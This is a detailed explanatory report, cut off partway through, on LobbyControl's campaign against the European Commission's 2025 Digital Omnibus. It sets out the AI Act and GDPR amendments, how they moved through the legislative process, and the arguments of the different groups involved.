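# LobbyControl's campaign against the European Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus

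## What is the Digital Omnibus, and how has LobbyControl campaigned against it?

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two draft laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 19 November 2025. One amends the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and the other amends the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several related laws on data, online tracking and cybersecurity. The Commission presents the package as simplification. LobbyControl, a German non-profit that researches and campaigns on lobbying, sees it as a rollback of digital rights that follows the wishes of large technology companies. It has campaigned against the package since the week before publication, often with Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches and campaigns on corporate lobbying. The AI part became law in July 2026. The data part was still under negotiation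 at the end of November 2026.

### The laws the package amends

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and classes systems as high-risk if they are used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding access to welfare benefits. Companies that put high-risk systems on the market must manage their risks, check their accuracy, document how they work and make sure that a person can oversee them. Lighter duties apply to some other systems. Chatbot operators, for instance, must make sure that users don't think they are talking to a human. Separate rules cover developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act's rules take effect in stages, and when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, most of the duties for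 high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026.

The GDPR (in German, DSGVO) has applied since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, and nobody may use such information without a legal ground. The best-known ground is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without asking, unless the person's rights outweigh the company's interest. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinion. People can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and national authorities can impose fines of up to four per cent of worldwide turnover. A companion law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires websites and apps to ask before they store or read information on a user's device, which is why many sites show cookie banners.

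An omnibus law changes many existing laws in a single act. The Commission under Ursula von der Leyen has used the method for a broad programme of deregulation that also covers environmental and social rules, and AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, numbers the digital package as the seventh. It consists of two separate proposals. COM(2025) 836, the AI omnibus, amends the AI Act. COM(2025) 837, the data omnibus, is much wider. The law firm behind Osborne Clarke's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025) lists among its objects the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, besides the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and some cybersecurity rules. (The Commission's own short name for this second proposal is simply "Digital Omnibus", which causes some confusion.)

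Some of the package is uncontroversial. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), welcomed the plans for reporting cyber incidents and noted that the AI omnibus would extend the lighter paperwork for small firms to somewhat larger ones. The dispute is about the substantive changes and the use of an omnibus to make them. Lawmakers normally expect the Commission to provide an impact assessment with a major proposal. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects that the Commission has called substantive changes technical, has offered no comprehensive assessment of their effects and has relied on one-sided estimates of the savings. It adds that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies in markets they already dominate, a point LobbyControl also makes.

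### How an EU proposal becomes law

Only the Commission can formally propose a law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council must then agree on the text. In Parliament, a committee appoints a member as rapporteur to draft its amendments and lead its negotiators. In the Council, the governments of the member states negotiate under a presidency that rotates every six months. Who holds the presidency matters because it writes the compromise drafts. Denmark held it when the omnibus appeared, Cyprus in the first half of 2026 and Ireland in the second. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they settle their differences in closed talks with the Commission, known as trilogues, and then both vote on the result. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national legislation.

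The two halves of the package moved through this procedure at different speeds. Parliament and Council finished the AI omnibus by July 2026, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The member states did not agree their Council position on the data omnibus until 21 October 2026, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in its running file *Digitaler Omnibus*. LobbyControl therefore directed its campaign at different institutions as the two files progressed.

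### LobbyControl

The association's full name is LobbyControl – Initiative für Transparenz und Demokratie. It is based in Cologne, has an office in Berlin, and is a registered lobbyist. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register lists it as a non-governmental organisation (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). In a submission to a parliamentary hearing on that register, LobbyControl (2023) described its work as research, background analysis, political education and campaigning. It said its aims were a balanced and open lawmaking process, an end to covert influence on public debate, and the prevention of corruption.

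Foundations provide part of LobbyControl's funding. Its *Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) lists two supporters for that year, the Schöpflin Stiftung and Olin gGmbH. The association also asks the public for donations and supporting memberships, and invites courts to assign it payments from offenders, a common source of income for German charities.

Technology companies have been one of LobbyControl's main subjects for years. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy et al., 2021), a study it published with Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2021, mapped lobbying by large technology companies in Brussels. The two groups have since tracked the industry's lobbying spending there. Shortly before the omnibus appeared, they used the EU's transparency register to calculate that this spending had reached a record €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying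 as EU considers easing digital rules* also reported the figure. When the Commission's plans leaked in early November 2025, LobbyControl already had a settled view of who stood to gain.

### The campaign from November 2025 to October 2026

The campaign began with an open letter to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Digital Omnibus*, 127 organisations published it on 11 November 2025, eight days before the official proposal, based on a leaked draft. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory were among the signatories, who warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The English text, which Amnesty International's *Joint statement* reproduces with all the names, focuses on three laws. The signatories argued that the changes to the ePrivacy rules would make it easier to track what people do on their devices, that providers of risky AI tools could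 exempt themselves from their duties without telling anyone, and that companies could in effect judge their own compliance with the GDPR. They asked the Commission to enforce these laws, stop any attempt to reopen them, and involve civil society properly.

The letter exists in more than one German version, which has caused some confusion. LobbyControl's *Die EU muss hart erkämpften Schutz für digitale Menschenrechte bewahren* (2025) and the copy from the Vienna privacy organisation noyb (2025) use the same translation. The hackers' association Chaos Computer Club (2025) and the Berlin civil rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2025) published another. Both translate the same English letter from European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network of digital rights groups in Brussels. The letter gives the number of signatories as 127, which matches the number of names on Amnesty's list.

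On 13 November, LobbyControl, EDRi, Digitale Gesellschaft, the Chaos Computer Club, Amnesty and the digital policy association D64 followed up in Berlin with a joint press statement (Amnesty International, 2025). The statement put the number of signatories to the letter at 128, one more than the letter itself. In it, Felix Duffy, who handles the subject for LobbyControl, said that technology companies had worked for years to weaken data protection and the enforcement of EU digital rules, and now seemed to be succeeding. "The EU and the German government must not bow to this lobbying pressure," Duffy said (the original is in German). The six groups accused the German government of having pressed for some of the changes when almost all other member states wanted small adjustments at most.

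Germany was also about to host a European summit on "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. In the heading of its press release on the summit, LobbyControl argued that weaker data protection would mean more power for Big Tech. This argument became a regular part of its campaign. The German government and the Commission say lighter rules would help European firms, but LobbyControl replies that American firms are best placed to exploit the changes and that Europe would become more dependent on those firms.

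In January 2026 LobbyControl and its partner, Corporate Europe Observatory, published the campaign's main document, a 13-page English paper titled *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). It came out on 14 January, according to Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. The paper compares passages of the Commission's text with the demands of companies and trade associations and finds a close match. LobbyControl also published a German article that month on how Big Tech influences data protection and AI rules in Brussels. The signatories had asked the Commission in November not to go ahead with the proposal. Now that it was with the legislators, the two groups called on readers to press the European Parliament and national governments to reject the omnibus altogether.

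On 11 February 2026 it became known that Parliament's industry committee had chosen Aura Salla as its rapporteur for the data omnibus. Salla had been Meta's head of EU affairs from May 2020 to April 2023, and had lobbied Parliament on privacy rules in that role. Two weeks later, LobbyControl and six other watchdog groups asked the committee's coordinators to withdraw the appointment. Their letter, published by Transparency International EU in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), gives two main reasons. The first is that Meta had a strong interest in a weaker GDPR, having paid or faced €2.6 billion in fines under it over five years. The second is that Salla had not listed her Meta job as a potential conflict of interest in her mandatory declaration as rapporteur, although the watchdogs read Parliament's code of conduct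 as requiring it.

LobbyControl wrote to its supporters about the case in a newsletter, which the German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst quotes at length in its post *Putting US tech companies in their place* (2026). LobbyControl called the appointment a textbook example of lobbying and promised to watch the coming negotiations closely and expose the influence of Google, Meta, Apple and others. It also asked for general rules on moves between politics and business, a long-standing concern of the association that is separate from data protection.

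The campaign's most recent large publication appeared on 28 October 2026, a week after the Council agreed its position on the data omnibus. In *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, Duffy (2026) and Bram Vranken argue that industry lobbying, with support from Germany and Ireland, turned the member states away from an earlier, more protective position. The campaign's audience had changed again, from Parliament to the governments in the Council.

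LobbyControl has relied on research, letters and press work throughout, and does not appear to have run its own petition against the omnibus. LobbyControl's public appeal on technology policy, *Jetzt Appell unterschreiben* (2025), instead asks the EU to break up Google. Other groups did start petitions against the package. WeMove Europe's *Keep Big Tech Accountable!* (2026) demanded that the Commission keep the AI Act's full timetable and leave the GDPR and the EU's two laws on online platforms unchanged. Greens/EFA, the green group in the European Parliament, started another with nine members of Parliament. EDRi (2026) also reported that it had co-organised a visual street action against Big Tech lobbying around the summit of EU leaders on 18 and 19 June 2026.

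### Allies and their differences

All six groups behind the joint press statement had signed the November letter, as had Corporate Europe Observatory and noyb. Other signatories included trade unions, environmental groups, Wikimedia Deutschland, the German professional association of data protection officers and a Norwegian public body, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud. A different and much smaller group signed the letter to the industry committee about Salla. All seven signatories describe themselves there as watchdog organisations, and neither noyb nor EDRi is among them. LobbyControl signed both letters, and links people who study lobbying with people who study data protection law.

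The digital rights groups also did much work of their own. noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems and known mainly for legal complaints against companies, has concentrated on the text of the GDPR. When a draft by the Irish Council presidency leaked, noyb attacked it in *KI* as a plan for the "digital expropriation" of Europeans, arguing that it would put the profits of AI companies above fundamental rights. LobbyControl draws on this legal work. In their January paper, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory cite noyb and EDRi for the argument that the new definition of personal data would make a universal rule subjective, and add their own material on which companies had asked for the new definition.

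Two larger institutions made their case separately. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer organisations, is not listed among the signatories to the November letter, although its Norwegian counterpart is. It instead submitted a detailed position paper, *Digitaler Omnibus*, subtitled "missed aims, weakened rights", in which it criticises gaps in the protection against tracking and what it regards as disproportionate privileges for AI developers. vzbv also argues that consumers must trust digital services such as AI before they will accept them, and that the EU is putting at risk the trust on which innovation depends. The Austrian Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, signed the letter through its Brussels office, AK Europa, and published its own position in February 2026. It complains that the Commission wants to change laws that had barely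 begun to apply or did not yet fully apply. It also expects the postponement of the AI rules to create further legal uncertainty, which the Commission had promised to reduce.

The joint press statement of November 2025 already showed most of these differences in emphasis. Lena Rohrbach of Amnesty spoke of human rights and called the omnibus a wolf in sheep's clothing. Tom Jennissen of Digitale Gesellschaft was hardest on the German government, saying it blamed data protection for its own failures in digitalisation. Svea Windwehr of D64 warned that the large cloud companies would benefit most, which is close to LobbyControl's argument. In *EU-Omnibusgesetze*, a briefing for the Berlin association PowerShift, Müller (2026) treats the EU's omnibus laws together as a weakening of human rights, environmental and consumer protection. These positions are compatible, but they lead to different priorities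 once negotiators begin to trade one provision against another.

In September 2026 a new coalition called "Kill the Cookie Banner" backed the Commission's idea of doing away with most cookie banners. Rudl (2026) reported in *Neues Bündnis will das Ende der Cookie-Banner einläuten* that the advertising industry was fighting the idea hard. Eight months earlier, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory had condemned the Commission's cookie plans because moving the cookie rule from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR would bring new exceptions to consent. The Commission also proposed letting browsers send a user's choice to websites automatically, which vzbv discusses separately from the move to the GDPR. Someone can support the automatic signal and still oppose the exceptions, but demanding that legislators reject the whole package means rejecting the signal too. It is unclear whether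 LobbyControl has joined the coalition.

The latest appeal was narrower than the earlier ones. On 30 November 2026, a broad European alliance called on Parliament and the member states to reject the contested parts of the Digital Omnibus, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a report by the German technology news service heise online. A year earlier, the 127 organisations had wanted the Commission to reopen none of these laws. By the time of the new appeal, the AI omnibus had been law for months, and only the data omnibus was still in dispute. LobbyControl's role in the alliance, if any, is also unclear.

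## What did LobbyControl object to in the AI Act changes, and what became law?

In their January 2026 paper, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that the AI omnibus would abolish a registration duty for systems that companies themselves exempt from the high-risk rules, postpone those rules, and let more companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Parliament and the Council largely met the first objection by keeping the registration duty. They adopted the full delay. They also widened the use of sensitive data, but under a stricter test than the Commission had proposed.

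### Registration

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems in the high-risk areas listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules. To be exempt, a system must pose no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, but it might cover software that converts CVs into a common format.

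The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, makes this judgment itself and needs no authority's approval. Under the 2024 Act, the provider must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. It must then register itself and the system in an EU database (Article 49(2)). It must also give the written assessment to national authorities on request. The database is public, except for a closed section for police, migration and border control systems.

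The European Commission proposed deleting Article 49(2) and keeping the rest. It reasoned that registering these systems would be a disproportionate burden because they pose no significant risk. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and proposed texts, rates the reduction in administrative work as significant.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl replied that self-assessment was already a loophole, which the technology industry had won in the original negotiations, and that the register was meant to compensate for it. They argued that without the register, companies would have a "blank check" and face no accountability mechanism. This is an overstatement, because authorities could still have demanded the written assessment. But an authority can only ask about a system it knows of, and journalists, researchers and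 rejected job applicants have no right to ask for the assessment. The Commission's reasoning also depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, which a public register helps outsiders to check.

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), leaves Article 49(2) unchanged. According to its preamble, registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the legislators deleted two items from the information required by Annex VIII, so providers no longer have to briefly summarise why they consider the system not to be high-risk or name the member states where it is available. They must still enter their name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, its status on the market, and which of the four conditions they rely on. The public will therefore be able to see that a company regards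 its recruitment tool as performing a narrow procedural task, but not the company's reasons for that view.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) acknowledges that the legislators stopped one of the Commission's worst proposals, but criticises the loss of information. The legislators also postponed Article 6 together with the other high-risk rules, so providers will have little reason to register exempted systems before December 2027.

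### The delay and the missing standards

The omnibus moved both starting dates for the high-risk duties. Originally, stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas were to comply first, and systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, were to comply a year later.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
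| Systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after that confirmation, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. Under the Commission's version it could have been shorter. Had the Commission confirmed on 1 March 2027 that enough support was available, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun on 1 September of that year. Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations. They took the Commission's latest possible dates and fixed them. Companies can now plan for a known date, and the Commission has no power to change it, as Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement how the EU AI Act changes* points out. The price is that early standards will no longer bring an early start.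 (The Commission had justified the lack of an impact assessment by saying that there were no policy options worth comparing. On the timetable, at least, the legislators found one.)

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the delay would let companies release risky systems for at least another year "without any safeguards", and would give lobbyists time to weaken the Act further. The first claim is too broad. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the amendments do not suspend the bans on some practices or the duties for general-purpose models, and that most transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026. The GDPR also continues to apply. The delay postpones duties that bind a company before anything goes wrong. Until December 2027, the AI Act won't require the maker of a hiring tool to manage its risks, test its accuracy or ensure that a person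 can oversee it.

The two groups also cited a claim by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, that the delay would obstruct the Act's bans and so keep emotion recognition and facial recognition in public spaces on the market for longer. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the omnibus did not change that date. The delay does affect uses of these technologies that the bans do not cover, because the Act lists emotion recognition and remote biometric identification among its high-risk uses.

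A rule on older systems supports the groups' case better, although their paper does not mention it. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only has to comply if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble to the final law, one unit sold before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, unless its design changes significantly. Under the original timetable, the same software would have had to comply from launch. The 2024 Act already exempted older systems, but the delay extends the exemption to products launched during a further 16 months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is hard to predict how many other systems will stay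 exempt, because companies often update their software and some updates will count as significant changes.

The Commission responded to the charge of leaving people unprotected by saying that the rules were not ready to be applied. The AI Act sets general duties, such as an appropriate level of accuracy. European standards bodies then write technical standards that spell out how to meet them, and a company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission reported that the standards were late and that member states were behind in designating the authorities and testing bodies the Act requires. A company can comply without a standard, but it must then work out for itself what is sufficient, and an authority may later disagree. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made a similar case in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), which calls the delay urgently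 needed and welcomes the legal certainty it brings.

EDRi argues that the Commission should have worked on standards, guidance and enforcement instead of reopening the law, though it doesn't claim that the standards were ready. The objection has some merit. The AI Act had given the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, a newsletter from the compliance software company iubenda, the Commission extended its consultation on that subject to 23 July, ten days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Companies therefore lacked guidance, and the Commission was partly responsible. This is a good case for some delay, but it doesn't show that 16 months was the right length.

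In the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU call on the Commission to have standards and guidance in place in good time, but the rules' new start dates apply even if they are not ready. If the standards are late again, the legislators will have to choose between enforcing the rules without them and passing another delay.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A company usually needs to know applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether a hiring tool rejects more applicants of one origin than another. The GDPR restricts the use of such data, so Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed to move this exception to a new Article 4a and widen it, arguing that other AI systems can discriminate too.

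Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl read this as an extension to all AI systems, based on companies' own assessment of what is necessary. They are right about the scope, but the sentence they quote comes from the first paragraph of Article 4a, which covers only providers of high-risk systems. The second paragraph extended the exception to providers of any other AI system or model, and to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, whether high-risk or not. The Commission had also lowered the threshold for high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

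The groups' conclusion that companies could now gather people's most sensitive data to train AI is weaker, because Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data only for detecting and correcting bias. The company must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit re-use, control access, keep the data from other parties, delete the data after correcting the bias, and record why the data was needed. Nobody has to approve the company's reasoning in advance, so the groups have a point about self-assessment. The broader permission to train AI on personal data is part of the data omnibus.

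The two groups also question whether the exception is worth having. Citing research, they argue that statistical corrections for bias often fail and miss many forms of discrimination. They fear that companies will collect more sensitive data while giving a false impression of fairness. This argument is stronger against relying on correction than against detecting bias. A company that can't correct a biased system statistically can still learn from measuring the bias that it should stop using the system.

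The adopted Article 4a keeps the wide scope but restores the words "strictly necessary". For systems that are not high-risk, and for deployers, it also requires that the suspected bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The article allows these companies to use sensitive data to look for bias, but does not require them to look for it. EDRi remains opposed, and warns that the AI and data omnibuses together could turn the use of sensitive data from an exception into normal practice.

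### The route into law

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would begin on 2 August 2026, as originally planned, unless the amendments took effect first. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, and Parliament's two lead committees followed on 18 March, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the full Parliament approved its position later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators failed to reach agreement in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They struck a provisional deal in the early hours of 7 May.

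Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The centre-right European People's Party, the Social Democrats and the liberal Renew group cast 338 of the votes in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most Greens also voted for it, although their group had started a petition against the omnibus package. The Left was the only group in which a majority voted against the deal.

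In January, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warned of an emerging alliance between Big Tech and the far right in Parliament. The final vote on the AI omnibus offers little support for that. All 22 participating members of the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group abstained, as did 51 of 77 in Patriots for Europe and 62 of 75 in the European Conservatives and Reformists. However, members were voting on the whole compromise, so their votes are not evidence of their views on the delay or any other single provision.

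The Council adopted the law on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

### What the legislators added

The best-known addition is a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A second ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the Commission's proposal. The Council and Parliament each proposed a ban in March, after a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* cites as the background. Under the final law, both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

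The bans cover more than apps sold for "undressing" people. A provider also breaks the law if its general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

Under another late change, most of the AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety standards, describes the amendment in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a short-notice proposal that remained contentious for a long time. EDRi objects that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss other effects on workers, such as monitoring or a faster pace of work.

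The changes also move oversight of the largest technology companies from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office will supervise AI systems on very large online platforms and search engines, and many systems made by the same corporate group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises and impose fines. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl did not discuss this transfer of oversight in January.

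### Reactions to the result

According to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026), business associations welcomed the later deadlines but wanted more relief for industrial AI, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection. EDRi asked Parliament and the Council to reject the deal even though the register had been saved. It argued that reopening a law before its main provisions apply gives companies a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. It also objected that legislators had added new bans to a supposedly technical file while leaving emotion recognition of migrants legal. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026) lists the organisations that joined the call, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ARTICLE 19. Neither LobbyControl nor Corporate Europe Observatory is on that list, and LobbyControl does not appear to have published its own response to the final AI law.

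## What does LobbyControl object to in the data protection changes, and where do they stand?

In their January 2026 paper, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected to five changes in the data omnibus: a narrower definition of personal data, new limits on the right to see one's own data, a legal basis for training AI on personal data without consent, looser rules on automated decisions, and moving the cookie rules into the GDPR. The Council's negotiating position of 21 October 2026 meets some of these objections. It leaves the definition of personal data unchanged and keeps the cookie rules out of the GDPR, but it also keeps the permission for AI training and makes it easier to refuse access requests. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so trilogues had not begun by early December 2026, and the current rules still apply.

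### The definition of personal data

The GDPR applies only to data about identifiable people. Companies often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes, which whoever holds the key can reverse. Under the Commission's new Article 4(1), information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that company merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

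The Commission defends this wording by saying it follows the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The case concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key linking the codes to the people. The Court held that pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, Rijo 2026). The same comment can be personal data for the agency but not for a consultancy with no realistic way of finding out who wrote it. However, the Court also treated coded data as personal when its holder passes it to someone who can reasonably identify the people concerned.

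Suppose an advertising firm buys browsing records under a code. One record shows that user 4471 read three pages about diabetes on Monday night. A data broker has a list showing that user 4471 is Anna Schmidt, and the firm has no realistic way to get that list. Before the 2025 ruling, many data protection authorities would have applied the GDPR to the firm simply because somebody held the key. The position is now more complicated:

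| Does the GDPR apply when... | Current law, after the ruling | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| the firm analyses the record itself? | Probably not | No | No |
| the firm passes the record to the broker? | Yes | The firm could argue that it does not | Yes |
| the broker links the record to Schmidt? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Where the GDPR does not apply, Schmidt cannot ask the firm what data it holds about her or object to its use. The Commission's wording departs from the ruling mainly when the firm passes the record on. In that case, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warn, companies could sell coded data to brokers able to re-identify people. They are less convincing when they say that Meta and Google could escape the GDPR by claiming not to know whose data they hold. The test is whether a company can identify people, and companies with names and log-ins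 for many of their users often could. Still, the company would make the first assessment, and an authority would have to challenge it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions, also opposed the change in a joint opinion adopted on 11 February 2026. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technology expert Berjon objects on security grounds that advertising data would formally stop being personal, although hostile services have used such data to track soldiers and politicians.

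The Council softened the proposal by keeping the existing definition of personal data and adding an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. As *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes, such data is not personal for a third party who cannot identify the person, but passing it to someone who can counts as processing personal data. Companies that process data on another's behalf always remain subject to the GDPR. The Council's text is closer to the ruling than the Commission's was. Its effect will depend largely on how well companies must disguise the data, which the European Data Protection Board is to explain.

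### The right to see one's own data

People do not have to give a reason when they ask a company for their data. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 for a patient who wanted treatment records to make a claim against a dentist. Under Article 12(5), a company may charge for or refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it must prove that the request is so. The Commission proposed to let companies do the same when people "abuse" their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. To show that a request was excessive, a company would need only reasonable grounds for believing it was.

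Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object that people often need their data for disputes that aren't about data protection. Their main example is a case against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information on how the company's systems assigned trips, set prices and used ratings. Ola had argued that its own drivers were abusing their data protection rights. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose certain personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

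*Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed omnibus rules retrospectively to four workplace cases, including this one. All four had ended in successful lawsuits or action by authorities. The researchers concluded that under the new rules an employer could refuse a worker's request for information by arguing that the worker was collecting evidence for a labour dispute. Workers would then have to word their requests more precisely, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to get information the employer already had.

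This is a thought experiment, and a court might still have sided with the drivers, since wanting to know how an algorithm uses their data is arguably a data protection purpose. But they would have had to win that argument before seeing the data. The preamble to the Commission's proposal describes narrower cases, in which people provoke a refusal so that they can demand compensation, or offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. The objection would be much weaker if the Commission had limited the article itself to such cases.

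The Council kept the aim of making it easier to refuse requests. As Cornelißen notes, the Council's press release does not make clear how far the change goes, so it is uncertain whether a request made for a labour dispute could be refused.

### Training AI on personal data

Many AI developers already train models on personal data without consent, relying on legitimate interest. Lawyers disagree about whether collecting data from across the web can pass the required test, which weighs that interest against people's rights. The Commission's Article 88c would state that the development and operation of AI systems can rely on legitimate interest.

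Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that technology companies could then take almost any personal data from the internet, and that people's only option would be to opt out. They expect Meta, Google and X to gain most because of the data on their platforms. They also fear that AI models will reproduce personal data or link it incorrectly. In one case they cite, a Microsoft chatbot described a journalist as a child abuser because he had reported on child abuse trials.

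Industry associations reply that companies would still have to comply with the whole GDPR, including the balancing test. Their joint statement of 24 June 2026, published by FEDMA as *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise*, argues that European companies need a workable legal basis to compete in AI. noyb's *AI* disputes the economic argument on the grounds that most European companies have less data and capital than their American competitors. Both sides could be right, because a clearer rule can help a small European developer and still help Google more.

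For sensitive data, the Commission proposes a separate exception, Article 9(2)(k). It covers data that a developer did not want but could not fully avoid, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. Under Article 9(5), the developer must try to keep such data out and remove what it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must at least stop the data from appearing in the system's output or reaching others. The two groups quote these conditions, but their summary of the change as permission to train AI on highly sensitive data is too broad. The disproportionate-effort clause is the weak point, because removing data from a finished model can mean retraining it, which would give developers a ready excuse to leave the data in. The data protection authorities did not reject the exception but wanted a clearer scope, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*,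 slides from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The Council kept the legal basis for AI, now numbered Article 88bis. noyb says that under this text the interests of AI companies would automatically outweigh people's rights. Cornelißen instead reads Article 88bis as referring to the GDPR's ordinary rule on legitimate interest, which includes a balancing test. Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better, but a company could still cite an article written specially for AI whenever an authority found that its training failed the test.

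The Council's text is weaker than the Commission's on one safeguard. The Commission had promised people an unconditional right to object to the use of their data for AI. The Council refers instead to the ordinary right to object under Article 21, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets a company override the objection on compelling grounds. noyb points out that this right would apply even if the Council's text did not mention it.

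For sensitive data, however, the Council narrowed the proposal. A Council presidency note suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, and the October position follows this approach. According to Cornelißen, a developer may keep sensitive data it finds only if deleting it is technically impossible.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by machines if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the person has explicitly agreed. The Commission proposed rewording the article to list when automated decisions are allowed, rather than state a right not to be subject to them. It also proposed that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

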